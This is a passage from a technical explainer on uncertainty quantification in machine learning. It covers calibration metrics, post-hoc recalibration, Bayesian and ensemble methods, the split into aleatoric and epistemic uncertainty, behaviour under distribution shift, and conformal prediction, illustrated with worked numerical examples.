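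A fairly simple remedy may be to square the gaps in a binned calibration error instead of taking their absolute size. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that this can remove the incentive to misreport, provided that the bins are chosen without using the outcomes. The paper adds that evaluators can't just apply a truthful two-class measure to the confidence of a classifier's top answer, and offers a corrected version for that case.

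Developers may choose whichever model or correction has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). This favors uninformative confidence scores, even though developers rarely game the metric on purpose.

### Measuring discrimination

AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of those pairs, and the two tie in 1,059. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the constant forecast, so the system's confidence carries only a little information about which answers are right.

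A risk-coverage curve shows how much that information helps someone who can decline the doubtful cases. "Coverage" here means the share of questions the system answers, not the coverage of a prediction set. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence and plots the error rate among the most confident ones as the share kept grows. The example system has an error rate of 31% if it answers everything and 25% if it answers only the 60 questions where it has 90% confidence. Six percentage points is a small improvement for declining 40% of the questions. The constant forecast gives every answer the same score, so any selection is arbitrary and the expected curve is flat at 31%.

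Lowering 90% to 75% does not change this curve, because the order of the answers stays the same. It does correct the error rate that users would expect. Anyone who trusted the original 90% would have expected 6 errors among the 60 answers, and there were 15.

### Intervals for numerical predictions

When a system predicts a quantity as an interval, evaluators can count how often its intervals contain the true value. Suppose a weather model issues a 95% interval for the maximum temperature on each of 100 days, and 88 intervals contain the actual maximum. If the intervals were well calibrated and the days independent, the count would rarely fall outside the range of about 91 to 99. The model is probably overconfident, giving intervals that are too narrow.

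Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) stress in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a method can have the right coverage even if its model of the world is wrong, and that coverage at one level doesn't guarantee coverage at others. For example, a model's 95% intervals might have the right coverage while its 50% intervals contain the truth only 30% of the time. Very wide intervals can reach any level of coverage, so the fair comparison is between the widths of intervals with the same coverage.

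Physicists often use another check, which doesn't require choosing a level. They divide each error by the standard deviation the model predicted for it. If the uncertainties are right and roughly follow a bell curve, the results should average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. A standard deviation of 2 would mean the true errors are typically twice as large as predicted. The log score also works for quantities. It uses the probability density the model assigned to the value that occurred, and it penalises distributions that are too wide as well as those that are narrow but centred on the wrong value.

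### Calibration within groups

A weather model whose intervals contain the true value on every summer day but only 90% of winter days could still have 95% coverage over the year. Probabilities can also be correct overall but wrong for particular groups. Suppose 20 of the 40 low-confidence answers in the example were about adults and 20 about children. The system was right on 16 of the questions about adults and 8 of those about children. Its 60% confidence is correct for all 40 answers together, but 20 points too low for those about adults and 20 points too high for those about children.

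Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. For each group S and each confidence level v, a share v of the answers given for S with confidence v must be correct. The groups may overlap. For example, if the list includes children, female patients and patients with diabetes, a girl with diabetes counts in all three.

The basic algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, shifts those predictions to match the observed frequency, and searches again. A shift for one group can disturb the calibration of another, but the process eventually stops because each shift lowers the mean squared error on the data by the gap squared times the share of cases shifted, and that error can't fall below zero. In the example, moving the adults to 80% and the children to 40% lowers the Brier score by 0.016, compared with 0.0135 for correcting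 the overconfidence in the high-confidence group.

Checking calibration within small groups takes more data. With 8 right answers to 20 questions about children, the 95% interval for accuracy on such questions runs from about 0.19 to 0.61. A developer who checks hundreds of small groups will find many large gaps between confidence and accuracy that are only noise, and correcting them would make the system worse on new cases.

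### Four ways to correct a trained model

Recalibration, or post-hoc calibration, adjusts a trained model's output without changing the model. Developers compare the model's scores with the true outcomes on a calibration set, which contains cases the model didn't train on, and fit a function that turns each score into a better-calibrated probability. The main methods differ in how flexible that function is.

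**Platt scaling** takes a single raw score z for each case. In a two-class neural network, z is the logit (the logarithm of the odds), which the network turns into a probability with an S-shaped function σ. Platt scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b), and developers choose the a and b that give the best log score on the calibration set. In the example, a = 0.39 and b = 0.25 turn 90% into 75% and leave 60% unchanged. Two numbers can fit two groups exactly, but with a wider range of scores the fit would normally be only approximate.

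**Temperature scaling** divides the raw scores for all the classes by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the model converts them into probabilities as usual. Developers again choose T by the log score on the calibration set. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 moves them apart. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

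With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%, exactly matching the high-confidence group's accuracy. But confidence of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 1.22 to 1, or 55%. This makes the low-confidence group underconfident, since 60% was already correct. Even the best-fitting temperature for these 100 answers, about 1.94, leaves nearly the same error.

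**Isotonic regression** fits a step function to scores and outcomes, assuming only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It chooses the steps that minimize squared error. The method sorts the cases by score and starts with a separate step for each score. Wherever a step is higher than the one after it, the method merges the two and uses the average outcome of their cases. The output for a new case is the height of the step where its score falls. In the example, the steps are 60% and 75%, which match the accuracy of the two groups. If 33 of the 40 low-confidence answers had been right, the lower-confidence step would have been higher than the other, and the method would have merged all 100 answers into one step at 78%.

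This freedom is risky when data are scarce. If the five highest-scoring cases in the calibration set are all correct, the top step will be at 100%, and one later error there will make the log score infinite. Histogram binning is a simpler, related method that assigns each fixed bin its observed frequency, without requiring those frequencies to rise with the score.

**Venn-Abers predictors** run isotonic regression twice for each new case, adding the case to the calibration set with an assumed outcome of 0 in the first run and 1 in the second. The output is the pair of probabilities from the two runs. For a new answer at 90% confidence in the example, these are 45/61 and 46/61, or 73.8% and 75.4%. A wide gap between them indicates that the calibration set has few similar cases. Users who need a single number can combine the pair with a standard formula, which here gives 74.2%. The method's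 mathematical guarantee requires only exchangeability, the assumption behind basic conformal prediction.

The table compares the results on the example. Platt scaling and isotonic regression share a row because they give the same answer here.

| Forecast | Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.662 | 0.58 |
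| Constant | 69% for both | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.619 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 2 | 75% and 55% | 0.02 | 0.2095 | 0.609 | 0.58 |
| Platt or isotonic | 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.607 | 0.58 |

The figures for the corrected forecasts are too favorable, because they come from the same 100 answers used to determine the correction. A fair test would use new answers.

### From overconfident to underconfident classifiers

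Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017. They tested neural networks that classified images and documents, and typically found an ECE between 4% and 10%. One of the worst, a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%. Isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0% and temperature scaling to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, raised it to 25.5%. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has more than 10,000 numbers to fit, and the calibration set had only 5,000 images.

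Guo and colleagues explain the overconfidence by how networks are trained. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still improve its log score on them by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on those images got worse. Larger networks and weaker safeguards against overfitting were associated with worse calibration, though the researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

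The 2017 finding is out of date for image classifiers, though many people still repeat it as a general fact about neural networks. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models in 2021 and found that several of the most accurate recent families were also well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer models are underconfident instead. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2% of images in the standard ImageNet test but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, which left ConvNeXt better calibrated.

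*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports underconfidence in medicine too, in three networks that classify microscope images of cervical cells. For two of the networks, the best temperature was about 0.25 in every round of the test, which sharpens the probabilities considerably. That was also the lowest value the researchers allowed, so the ideal temperature may be lower. Accuracy and AUROC stayed the same to four decimal places. Softening these probabilities on the assumption that every neural network is overconfident would have made their calibration worse.

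Underconfidence is often the safer error, as Hekler and colleagues suggest for medicine, but it can create unnecessary work. A clinic that sends every scan below 90% confidence to a doctor will send too many if the answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right 95% of the time.

### Which correction works best

Two large comparisons from 2026 support partly conflicting recommendations. In one, Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five methods on two-class problems with tabular data. Venn-Abers predictors lowered the log score by 14.2% on average, and beta calibration, which fits a somewhat more flexible curve than Platt scaling, lowered it by 13.7%. Platt scaling lowered it by 9.8% on average but helped in only half of the cases. Isotonic regression slightly worsened the log score on average but improved the Brier score by 3.7%, a pattern that occasional predicted probabilities of 0 or 100%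 would produce.

Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They judged each method by how much it improved a given model's Brier score, which avoids comparing systems with different accuracy. A function that takes only the model's output as input can't add information that distinguishes the cases, so any expected improvement must come from better calibration. If the function merges cases that the model had separated, the Brier score gets worse, but the ECE wouldn't reflect the loss.

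By this standard, methods that fit smooth curves beat those that use bins or steps. Histogram binning did well on the ECE but often left the predictions worse overall. For two-class problems, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration, which all fit smooth curves with few parameters. On tabular data, Venn-Abers predictors barely improved on the uncorrected models, though they ranked fourth on a small set of image problems.

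The researchers probably disagree partly because they scored the methods differently. Manokhin and Grønhaug averaged the size of the changes, which favours a method that avoids rare but severe failures, and they found that Venn-Abers predictors had fewer of these. Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others, so narrow and large wins counted equally. Implementation also matters. Platt scaling did well when Berta and colleagues applied it to logits, but it harmed some models when they applied it directly to probabilities, as a widely used software library does.

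Both studies also have weaknesses. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so their corrected models had less to learn from, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the smaller training set from the effect of the correction. In the other study, the four researchers who ran the comparison also invented quadratic scaling and the winning method for problems with many classes, a restrained version of matrix scaling. They have published the code and data, so others can check the result.

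In these studies, the benefit of correction depends on the model. Berta and colleagues found that for older models on tabular data with two classes, no method consistently improved on leaving the output uncorrected. For images with many classes, more than 80% of the corrections outperformed the uncorrected model. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that some of the strongest models for tabular data seldom benefited from correction. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on models that answer questions about medical images. All three roughly halved the calibration error, to about 0.10, and none was clearly the best.

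A sensible developer would therefore plot the reliability diagram first, try a smooth method with few parameters, and keep it only if the Brier score improves on cases not used to fit it. Even then, how well the correction works depends on how closely later cases resemble the calibration set. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could increase a model's error on badly corrupted images.

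## Bayesian methods and ensembles

Bayesian methods and ensembles use several models, rather than adjusting the outputs of one as recalibration does, because many models usually fit the same training data about equally well. Their predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar cases, so the size of the differences is a rough measure of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use points on a chart to illustrate that the amount of ignorance depends on the range of models considered as well as on the data. A classifier has to draw a rectangle around all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and many rectangles do this. A new point in the middle falls inside all of them, so its label is certain, but a point near the edge falls inside only some, so its label is doubtful. If the classifier may also tilt its rectangles, more points become doubtful, although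 the data are the same.

### Averaging over models

Bayesian inference gives each candidate model a probability instead of just keeping it or ruling it out. For a neural network, a candidate is one setting of all the network's weights, written θ. The prior p(θ) is its probability before training, and the posterior p(θ | D) is its probability given the training data D. The prediction for a new case x is an average over all the candidates, weighted by the posterior:

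p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of every possible version of a model, weighted by each version's posterior probability. Suppose a retinal classifier had only three possible versions, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their estimates of a patient's risk of disease were 90%, 60% and 20%. The weighted average would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04, or 67%, whereas the most probable version alone would give 90%.

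Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. Even if each of a million weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 1,000,000 settings. Calculating the posterior probability of any one setting also requires a sum over all of them, to make the probabilities add up to one. In practice, a program draws a manageable number of settings from an approximate posterior and averages their predictions. The methods differ mainly in how they choose those settings.

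### Four approximations

Variational inference approximates the true posterior with a simpler distribution, trained to be as close to it as possible. Usually each weight has its own normal distribution, so training learns a mean and a spread for every weight, twice as many numbers as in an ordinary network. The loss penalises distributions that are far from the prior or whose sampled networks fit the data badly. To predict, a program samples many sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the results.

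Using a separate bell curve for each weight leaves out relationships between weights. If the data determine the sum of two weights but neither weight alone, the true posterior allows large changes that cancel out. Independent curves have to be narrow to keep the sum right. Training is also difficult. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that variational inference was promising on small image problems but hard to get working on larger ones. It did so badly on ad-click data that they left it out of the results.

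Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, so that the network depends less on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. For Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, so that each run uses a slightly different network, and average the outputs. Training takes about as much computation as usual, but prediction takes far more, since Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs for each image. How much the runs disagree also depends on the dropout rate, which developers choose.

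The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The steeper the rise, the more precisely the data determine a weight. The method fits a bell curve whose variance is the inverse of the curvature, so a single weight with a curvature of 4 gets a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The network does not need retraining, but the full table of curvatures for 10 million weights would have 100 trillion entries, so developers often apply the method only to the last layer. A last layer with 5,000 weights needs a table of 25 million entries, and at prediction time the program runs the rest of the network only once.

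The last-layer Laplace approximation may add very little to a single network. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, compared nine approximations on recordings of sleeping rodents. The last-layer Laplace approximation gave the same results as the network it started from, to the precision they reported. One likely reason is the size of the training set, which had 169 day-long recordings cut into more than 3.6 million four-second windows. That is probably enough data to leave little uncertainty about the last layer's weights once the earlier layers are fixed.

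A deep ensemble is simpler. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, run all of them on each new case, and average the probabilities. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and about five times as much storage. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.

Researchers disagree about whether ensembles count as Bayesian. Ovadia and colleagues classify them as non-Bayesian, while Sørensen and colleagues treat them as an approximation to the same average. The other three methods explore small variations around one solution, whereas the networks in an ensemble have different starting points and can reach quite different solutions. Some methods fall in between. SWAG, for example, continues training a finished network, records its weights along the way and fits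 a bell curve to them, which takes less computation than training several networks from scratch.

### Cheaper versions for large models

Few organisations could afford to train five copies of a large language model. Liang and colleagues note that such models have too many parameters for the usual approximations, and that outsiders often cannot access them. Developers can instead apply the same ideas to a small part of the model.

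A popular choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, while a correction formed by multiplying a 4,096 by 8 matrix by an 8 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536. Laplace-LoRA trains one correction and then applies the Laplace approximation to it. BLoB uses variational inference to learn normal distributions for the correction, and a LoRA ensemble trains several corrections for one shared model.

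*The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), still rates all three as high in computing demand because they require fine-tuning. It rates TFB, which adds uncertainty to a finished correction without further training, as medium. All four need access to the weights, so a customer who only sends questions to a company's model can't use them. The saving comes from sharing one underlying model across all the corrections, so if that model learned something false before fine-tuning, the corrected versions may well all repeat it.

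### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

Averaging hides the disagreement between models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that is known to be fair with one that could have any bias. The average probability of heads is 50% for both, although in the second case almost nothing is known about the coin. To recover the difference, researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. The standard formula is:

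H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The term on the left is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the outcome and the model. It measures how much uncertainty about the outcome would fall if we learned which model was right.

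Two equally probable models are enough to show how the split works.

| Predictions of the two models | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Learning which model is right would not help predict the outcome in the first row, but it would make the outcome certain in the second. A clinic with these estimates might pay for more data only in the second case.

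For numerical predictions, Haußmann and colleagues split the total variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose two equally probable weather models predict maximum temperatures of 20°C and 26°C, each with a standard deviation of 2°C. The aleatoric variance is 4. The epistemic variance is 9, because each prediction is 3°C from their average. The total variance is 13, or a standard deviation of about 3.6°C.

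### The dispute over the split

The formula is mathematically correct, but researchers disagree about whether its two terms are named accurately. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model class as well as the available measurements. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Collecting more data does not eliminate the line's errors. Some researchers therefore call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. Haußmann and colleagues add that physics limits this flexibility. A more detailed model could in principle predict the roll of a die, but in standard quantum mechanics no model could predict when an atom will decay.

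The definitions conflict even when the data and the model class are fixed. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, it is at its maximum in the second row of the table, where one model gives 0% and the other 100%. But some researchers define it by how many models remain plausible, which puts the same row close to the minimum because only two are left. For the coin that could have any bias, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty if all biases are equally probable. It therefore assigns much less epistemic uncertainty to someone who knows nothing about a coin than to someone who knows that it has either two heads or two tails.

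The two estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with many methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked cases almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which only epistemic estimates are supposed to detect. This isn't entirely surprising, since a network has no good basis for estimating how random an outcome is when its training data contained nothing like the input.

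Sørensen and colleagues ran a similar test on cases where two human experts disagreed about an animal's stage of sleep. Such cases should have high aleatoric uncertainty. As the theory predicts, the epistemic estimate was generally less useful for finding these cases. But the aleatoric estimate was not consistently better than total uncertainty, so splitting the total brought no reliable benefit.

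Kirchhof and colleagues think the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fails altogether for chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question has no single answer. More training wouldn't change that, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But if the conversation continues, it looks epistemic, because the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. Ou and colleagues also find the two categories too crude, and instead distinguish four sources of uncertainty: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the way a program picks tokens.

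These are good reasons not to present the two numbers as facts about the world, but the distinction can still be useful. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves think it helps developers choose which new examples to add to the training data. For other purposes, they recommend starting from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and using whichever estimates work best for it. That seems sensible, because developers can test how well an estimate predicts errors without agreeing on what to call it.

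### Evidential and credal methods

Evidential networks are designed to represent ignorance without running several models. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, while an evidential one outputs a distribution over those probabilities, which works much like a count of the evidence for each class. With two classes, counts of 1 and 1 give an average of 50% but allow any probability. Counts of 100 and 100 also average 50%, but put the probability between about 43% and 57%. Developers train one network and run it once per case, so the method takes little more computation than an ordinary classifier.

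Training is difficult because each example comes with a label but not with the correct amount of evidence, so the loss function has to include an assumption about it. Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Position*, report that with many of these loss functions epistemic uncertainty doesn't reliably shrink as data accumulate, although by definition it should. Some methods also need training examples of unfamiliar inputs, which can't represent everything a system might later encounter.

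Manchingal and Cuzzolin prefer credal methods, which output a set of probability distributions. If the five models in an ensemble estimate a patient's risk at 20%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 70%, their average is 44%, but a credal method called the credal wrapper would keep the range from 20% to 70%. Random-set networks, which Manchingal and Cuzzolin helped develop, can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them.

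Their main argument is that a single probability distribution can't fully express ignorance, and that Bayesian averaging removes it from the prediction. This is a good objection to reporting only the average, but a weaker one to Bayesian methods as a whole, because the posterior still contains the disagreement, and the entropy split gives 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty for the coin known to be fair and 0.28 for the coin of unknown bias. The objection is stronger against the prior. Treating all biases as equally probable means claiming, for example, a 10% chance that the coin lands heads less than a tenth of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for that claim, and using a set of distributions avoids making it.

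Sets are harder to act on, however. Suppose a doctor should treat any patient whose risk exceeds 30%. The doctor should treat a patient whose estimated risk is 44%, but a range of 20% to 70% doesn't settle the decision. The range may be the more honest answer if there is time for another test. If there isn't, the doctor needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. Wide ranges of probability are also hard to prove wrong, as very wide intervals are.

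The experimental case for credal methods is still weak. Manchingal and Cuzzolin claim better accuracy and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than Bayesian, ensemble and evidential methods, but the evidence comes partly from their own papers. They show two pictures that an ordinary network mislabelled with confidence of 87% and 95%. Their random-set network also got both wrong, but with confidence of only 33% and 4%. These examples illustrate the idea, but an ordinary network that was underconfident about everything might do as well on them. Manchingal and Cuzzolin acknowledge that working with sets requires heavy computation, that standard software is lacking, and that the usual scores don't apply directly. To compare a credal prediction with the others, researchers can reduce it to a single distribution at the centre of the set, but this discards the set's width, which was the reason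 for using it.

### How the methods hold up under distribution shift

The main practical argument for using several models is that their combined prediction should become less confident on unfamiliar data. A temperature fitted on clean images stays the same when the images change, but the members of an ensemble may start to disagree, and averaging their predictions then automatically lowers the confidence.

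Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 on images, text and advertising data. For two of the image datasets they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the data shifted, and on shifted advertising data it gave worse Brier scores than no correction at all. Ensembles performed best under shift on most measures. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't produce the same improvement, so size alone didn't explain the ensembles' advantage. Variational inference was the best method on handwritten digits but not on harder problems, which is a reason to distrust comparisons that use only small datasets.

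Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes that occur in real use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new mammography scanners and different ways of staining tissue. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than individual models, whichever correction the researchers used. Ensembles whose members started from large pretrained models gave the best results.

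Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it after averaging was often better on familiar data. For single models, the most effective remedy was adding unrelated texture images to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. This often worsened calibration on familiar data, and Roschewitz and colleagues advise against it for ensembles. They did not test Bayesian networks.

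Sørensen and colleagues, who did not use Monte Carlo dropout, trained their networks on recordings from ordinary mice from one source, then tested them on mice with a different genotype, on recordings from other laboratories, and on rats. The table shows results for one of their two network designs. The last column summarises the risk-coverage curve on the shifted recordings, so a lower number means fewer errors among the cases the system keeps.

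| Method | Log score, familiar mice | Log score, shifted recordings | Area under risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.054 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.054 |
| Variational inference | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.052 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.041 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.027 |

On familiar mice, the ensemble had no advantage over SWAG, which needs less computation, but it was clearly better on shifted recordings. It also halved the area under the risk-coverage curve compared with a single network, which matters to a laboratory that passes doubtful windows to an expert. The gains were smaller with the other network design, where the ensemble reduced the log score on shifted recordings only from 0.423 to 0.347. Combining SWAG with ensembling gave the best average rank on the log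 score across all the tests. The tests covered only rodent sleep, and four of the five shifted groups had at most eight recordings each.

A method can outperform others on degraded images and still perform poorly. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a deep ensemble on small photographs. At the strongest level of corruption, its accuracy fell from 95% to 58% and its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.206, but it was still the best method tested. BatchEnsemble, a substitute that uses fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights, showed almost no disagreement between members even on the corrupted images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found similar problems in models that classify satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling left one model's ECE at about 0.40, and ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian process, a type of model that usually becomes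 less certain further from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence. None of these three methods fully restored calibration.

Averaging can also make calibration worse. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared methods for predicting quantities from tables of data. On one of its two datasets, a single model was the best calibrated both before and after a shift in the data, although the deep ensemble had the best log score after the shift. Averaging usually widens the predicted range, which improves the calibration of an overconfident model but worsens that of an underconfident one. Many recent image classifiers are underconfident on familiar data, so an ensemble of them may not be better calibrated on that data than a single model.

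## Conformal prediction

Ensembles tend to be less confident on unfamiliar data, but their construction does not guarantee how often their predictions will be right. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee, on average and under one assumption. If the user accepts an error rate of 10%, the prediction sets will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, imagine a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier might predict "B", perhaps with a probability of 75%. A conformal predictor set to 95% confidence might output "B or D", and the doctor could then order a test to distinguish the two.

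### The algorithm

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n calibration cases with known answers, none of which the model saw in training.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly its true label fits the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true label.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The kth smallest calibration score is the threshold.
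4. For a new case, score every possible label as if it were the true one, and return all the labels that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and α is 0.1. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.28. For a new patient whose three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the set contains the first two. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, it would contain only the first.

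If four labels each had a probability of 0.25, none would reach the 0.28 cutoff and the set would be empty. With fewer than nine calibration cases at α = 0.1, k would be larger than n, and only the full list of labels would be guaranteed to meet the 90% coverage target. For the same reason, a 99% target needs at least 99 calibration cases before the method can guarantee coverage with a smaller set.

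Splitting the data means the model can't learn from the calibration cases. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model for each new case and each candidate label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is practical only for a few mathematically convenient kinds of model, such as ridge regression, and not for deep neural networks. A compromise called the jackknife+ makes better use of the data than splitting does, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker.

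### Why the coverage holds

Exchangeability means that the 19 calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new patient's true label is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores, from smallest to largest. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when the label's score is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

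In general the probability is k/(n + 1). Because of the rounding in step 3, this is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. With ten calibration cases, using the ninth smallest score would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%, while using the tenth, as the correct rule requires, gives 91%.

The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. A program could reach 90% coverage without using any information about the patient, by returning every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time. Researchers therefore compare set sizes at equal coverage, as they do with intervals.

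The 90% is also an average over the different sets of calibration cases a developer could collect. If the cases are independent draws, the true coverage from a set of 19 has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and about one developer in 12 would have coverage below 80% without knowing it. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

### Scores, intervals and distributions

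The guarantee holds for any choice of score, but the choice affects which cases get large sets. The simple score in the example applies the same cut-off to every label. Ashby and colleagues also describe adaptive prediction sets, which add labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. These sets are larger when the model spreads its probability over many labels. A regularised version penalises labels far down the ranking, because their tiny probabilities are unstable.

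Sets can still be too large to help. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, Ashby and colleagues report that a method designed to shorten the sets averaged 2.80 options at a 90% target, so it ruled out only about one of the four. Its developers had tested it on Llama 2, an old model, and a stronger one should do better. Another method aims to produce as many single-label sets as possible, because a person usually has to make the choice when a set is larger.

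When the prediction is a quantity, the simplest score is the size of the error. If the 18th smallest of 19 past errors in a temperature forecast is 3°C, every new forecast gets an interval of plus or minus 3°C, whether the day is settled or stormy. Conformalised quantile regression, which Nguyen and colleagues credit to Romano and colleagues, varies the width from day to day. The model first predicts a low and a high value for each day, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score is the distance by which the actual temperature falls outside that range, and it is negative if the temperature falls inside. If the threshold is 0.8°C, a predicted range of 18 to 24°C becomes 17.2 to 24.8°C, and one of 20 to 21°C becomes 19.2 to 21.8°C. If the original ranges were too wide, the threshold is negative and the intervals shrink.

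Bellotti and Zhao compare conformal intervals with intervals from another method, QD-Soft, on two datasets, one of them a set of X-rays used to estimate bone age. On the X-rays, the conformal intervals had close to the intended coverage at each level, while QD-Soft's coverage was far too high at some levels and far too low at others. On the other dataset, both methods' coverage was slightly too low, but the conformal intervals were closer to the target.

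The ranking argument can also produce a whole probability distribution. If we add each of the 19 past errors, this time with its sign, to a new forecast of 20°C, the resulting 19 temperatures divide the scale into 20 intervals. Under exchangeability, the actual temperature has a 5% chance of landing in each. Allen and colleagues' article in the *Philosophical Transactions* theme issue offers another way to construct such distributions.

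A Bayesian model can also supply the score. Conformal calibration widens the prediction sets to restore coverage if the model's prior is badly wrong, but the sets stay small if the prior is good. Nguyen and colleagues describe Deliu and Liseo's article in the same issue as a study of how to balance the two methods, with the Bayesian part making predictions informative and the conformal part ensuring the correct long-run error rate.

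### What the average leaves out

Suppose a clinic requests 90% coverage. The prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of adults, who make up four fifths of the patients, but only 70% of children. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the theorem holds even though the sets omit the true diagnosis for 30% of children.

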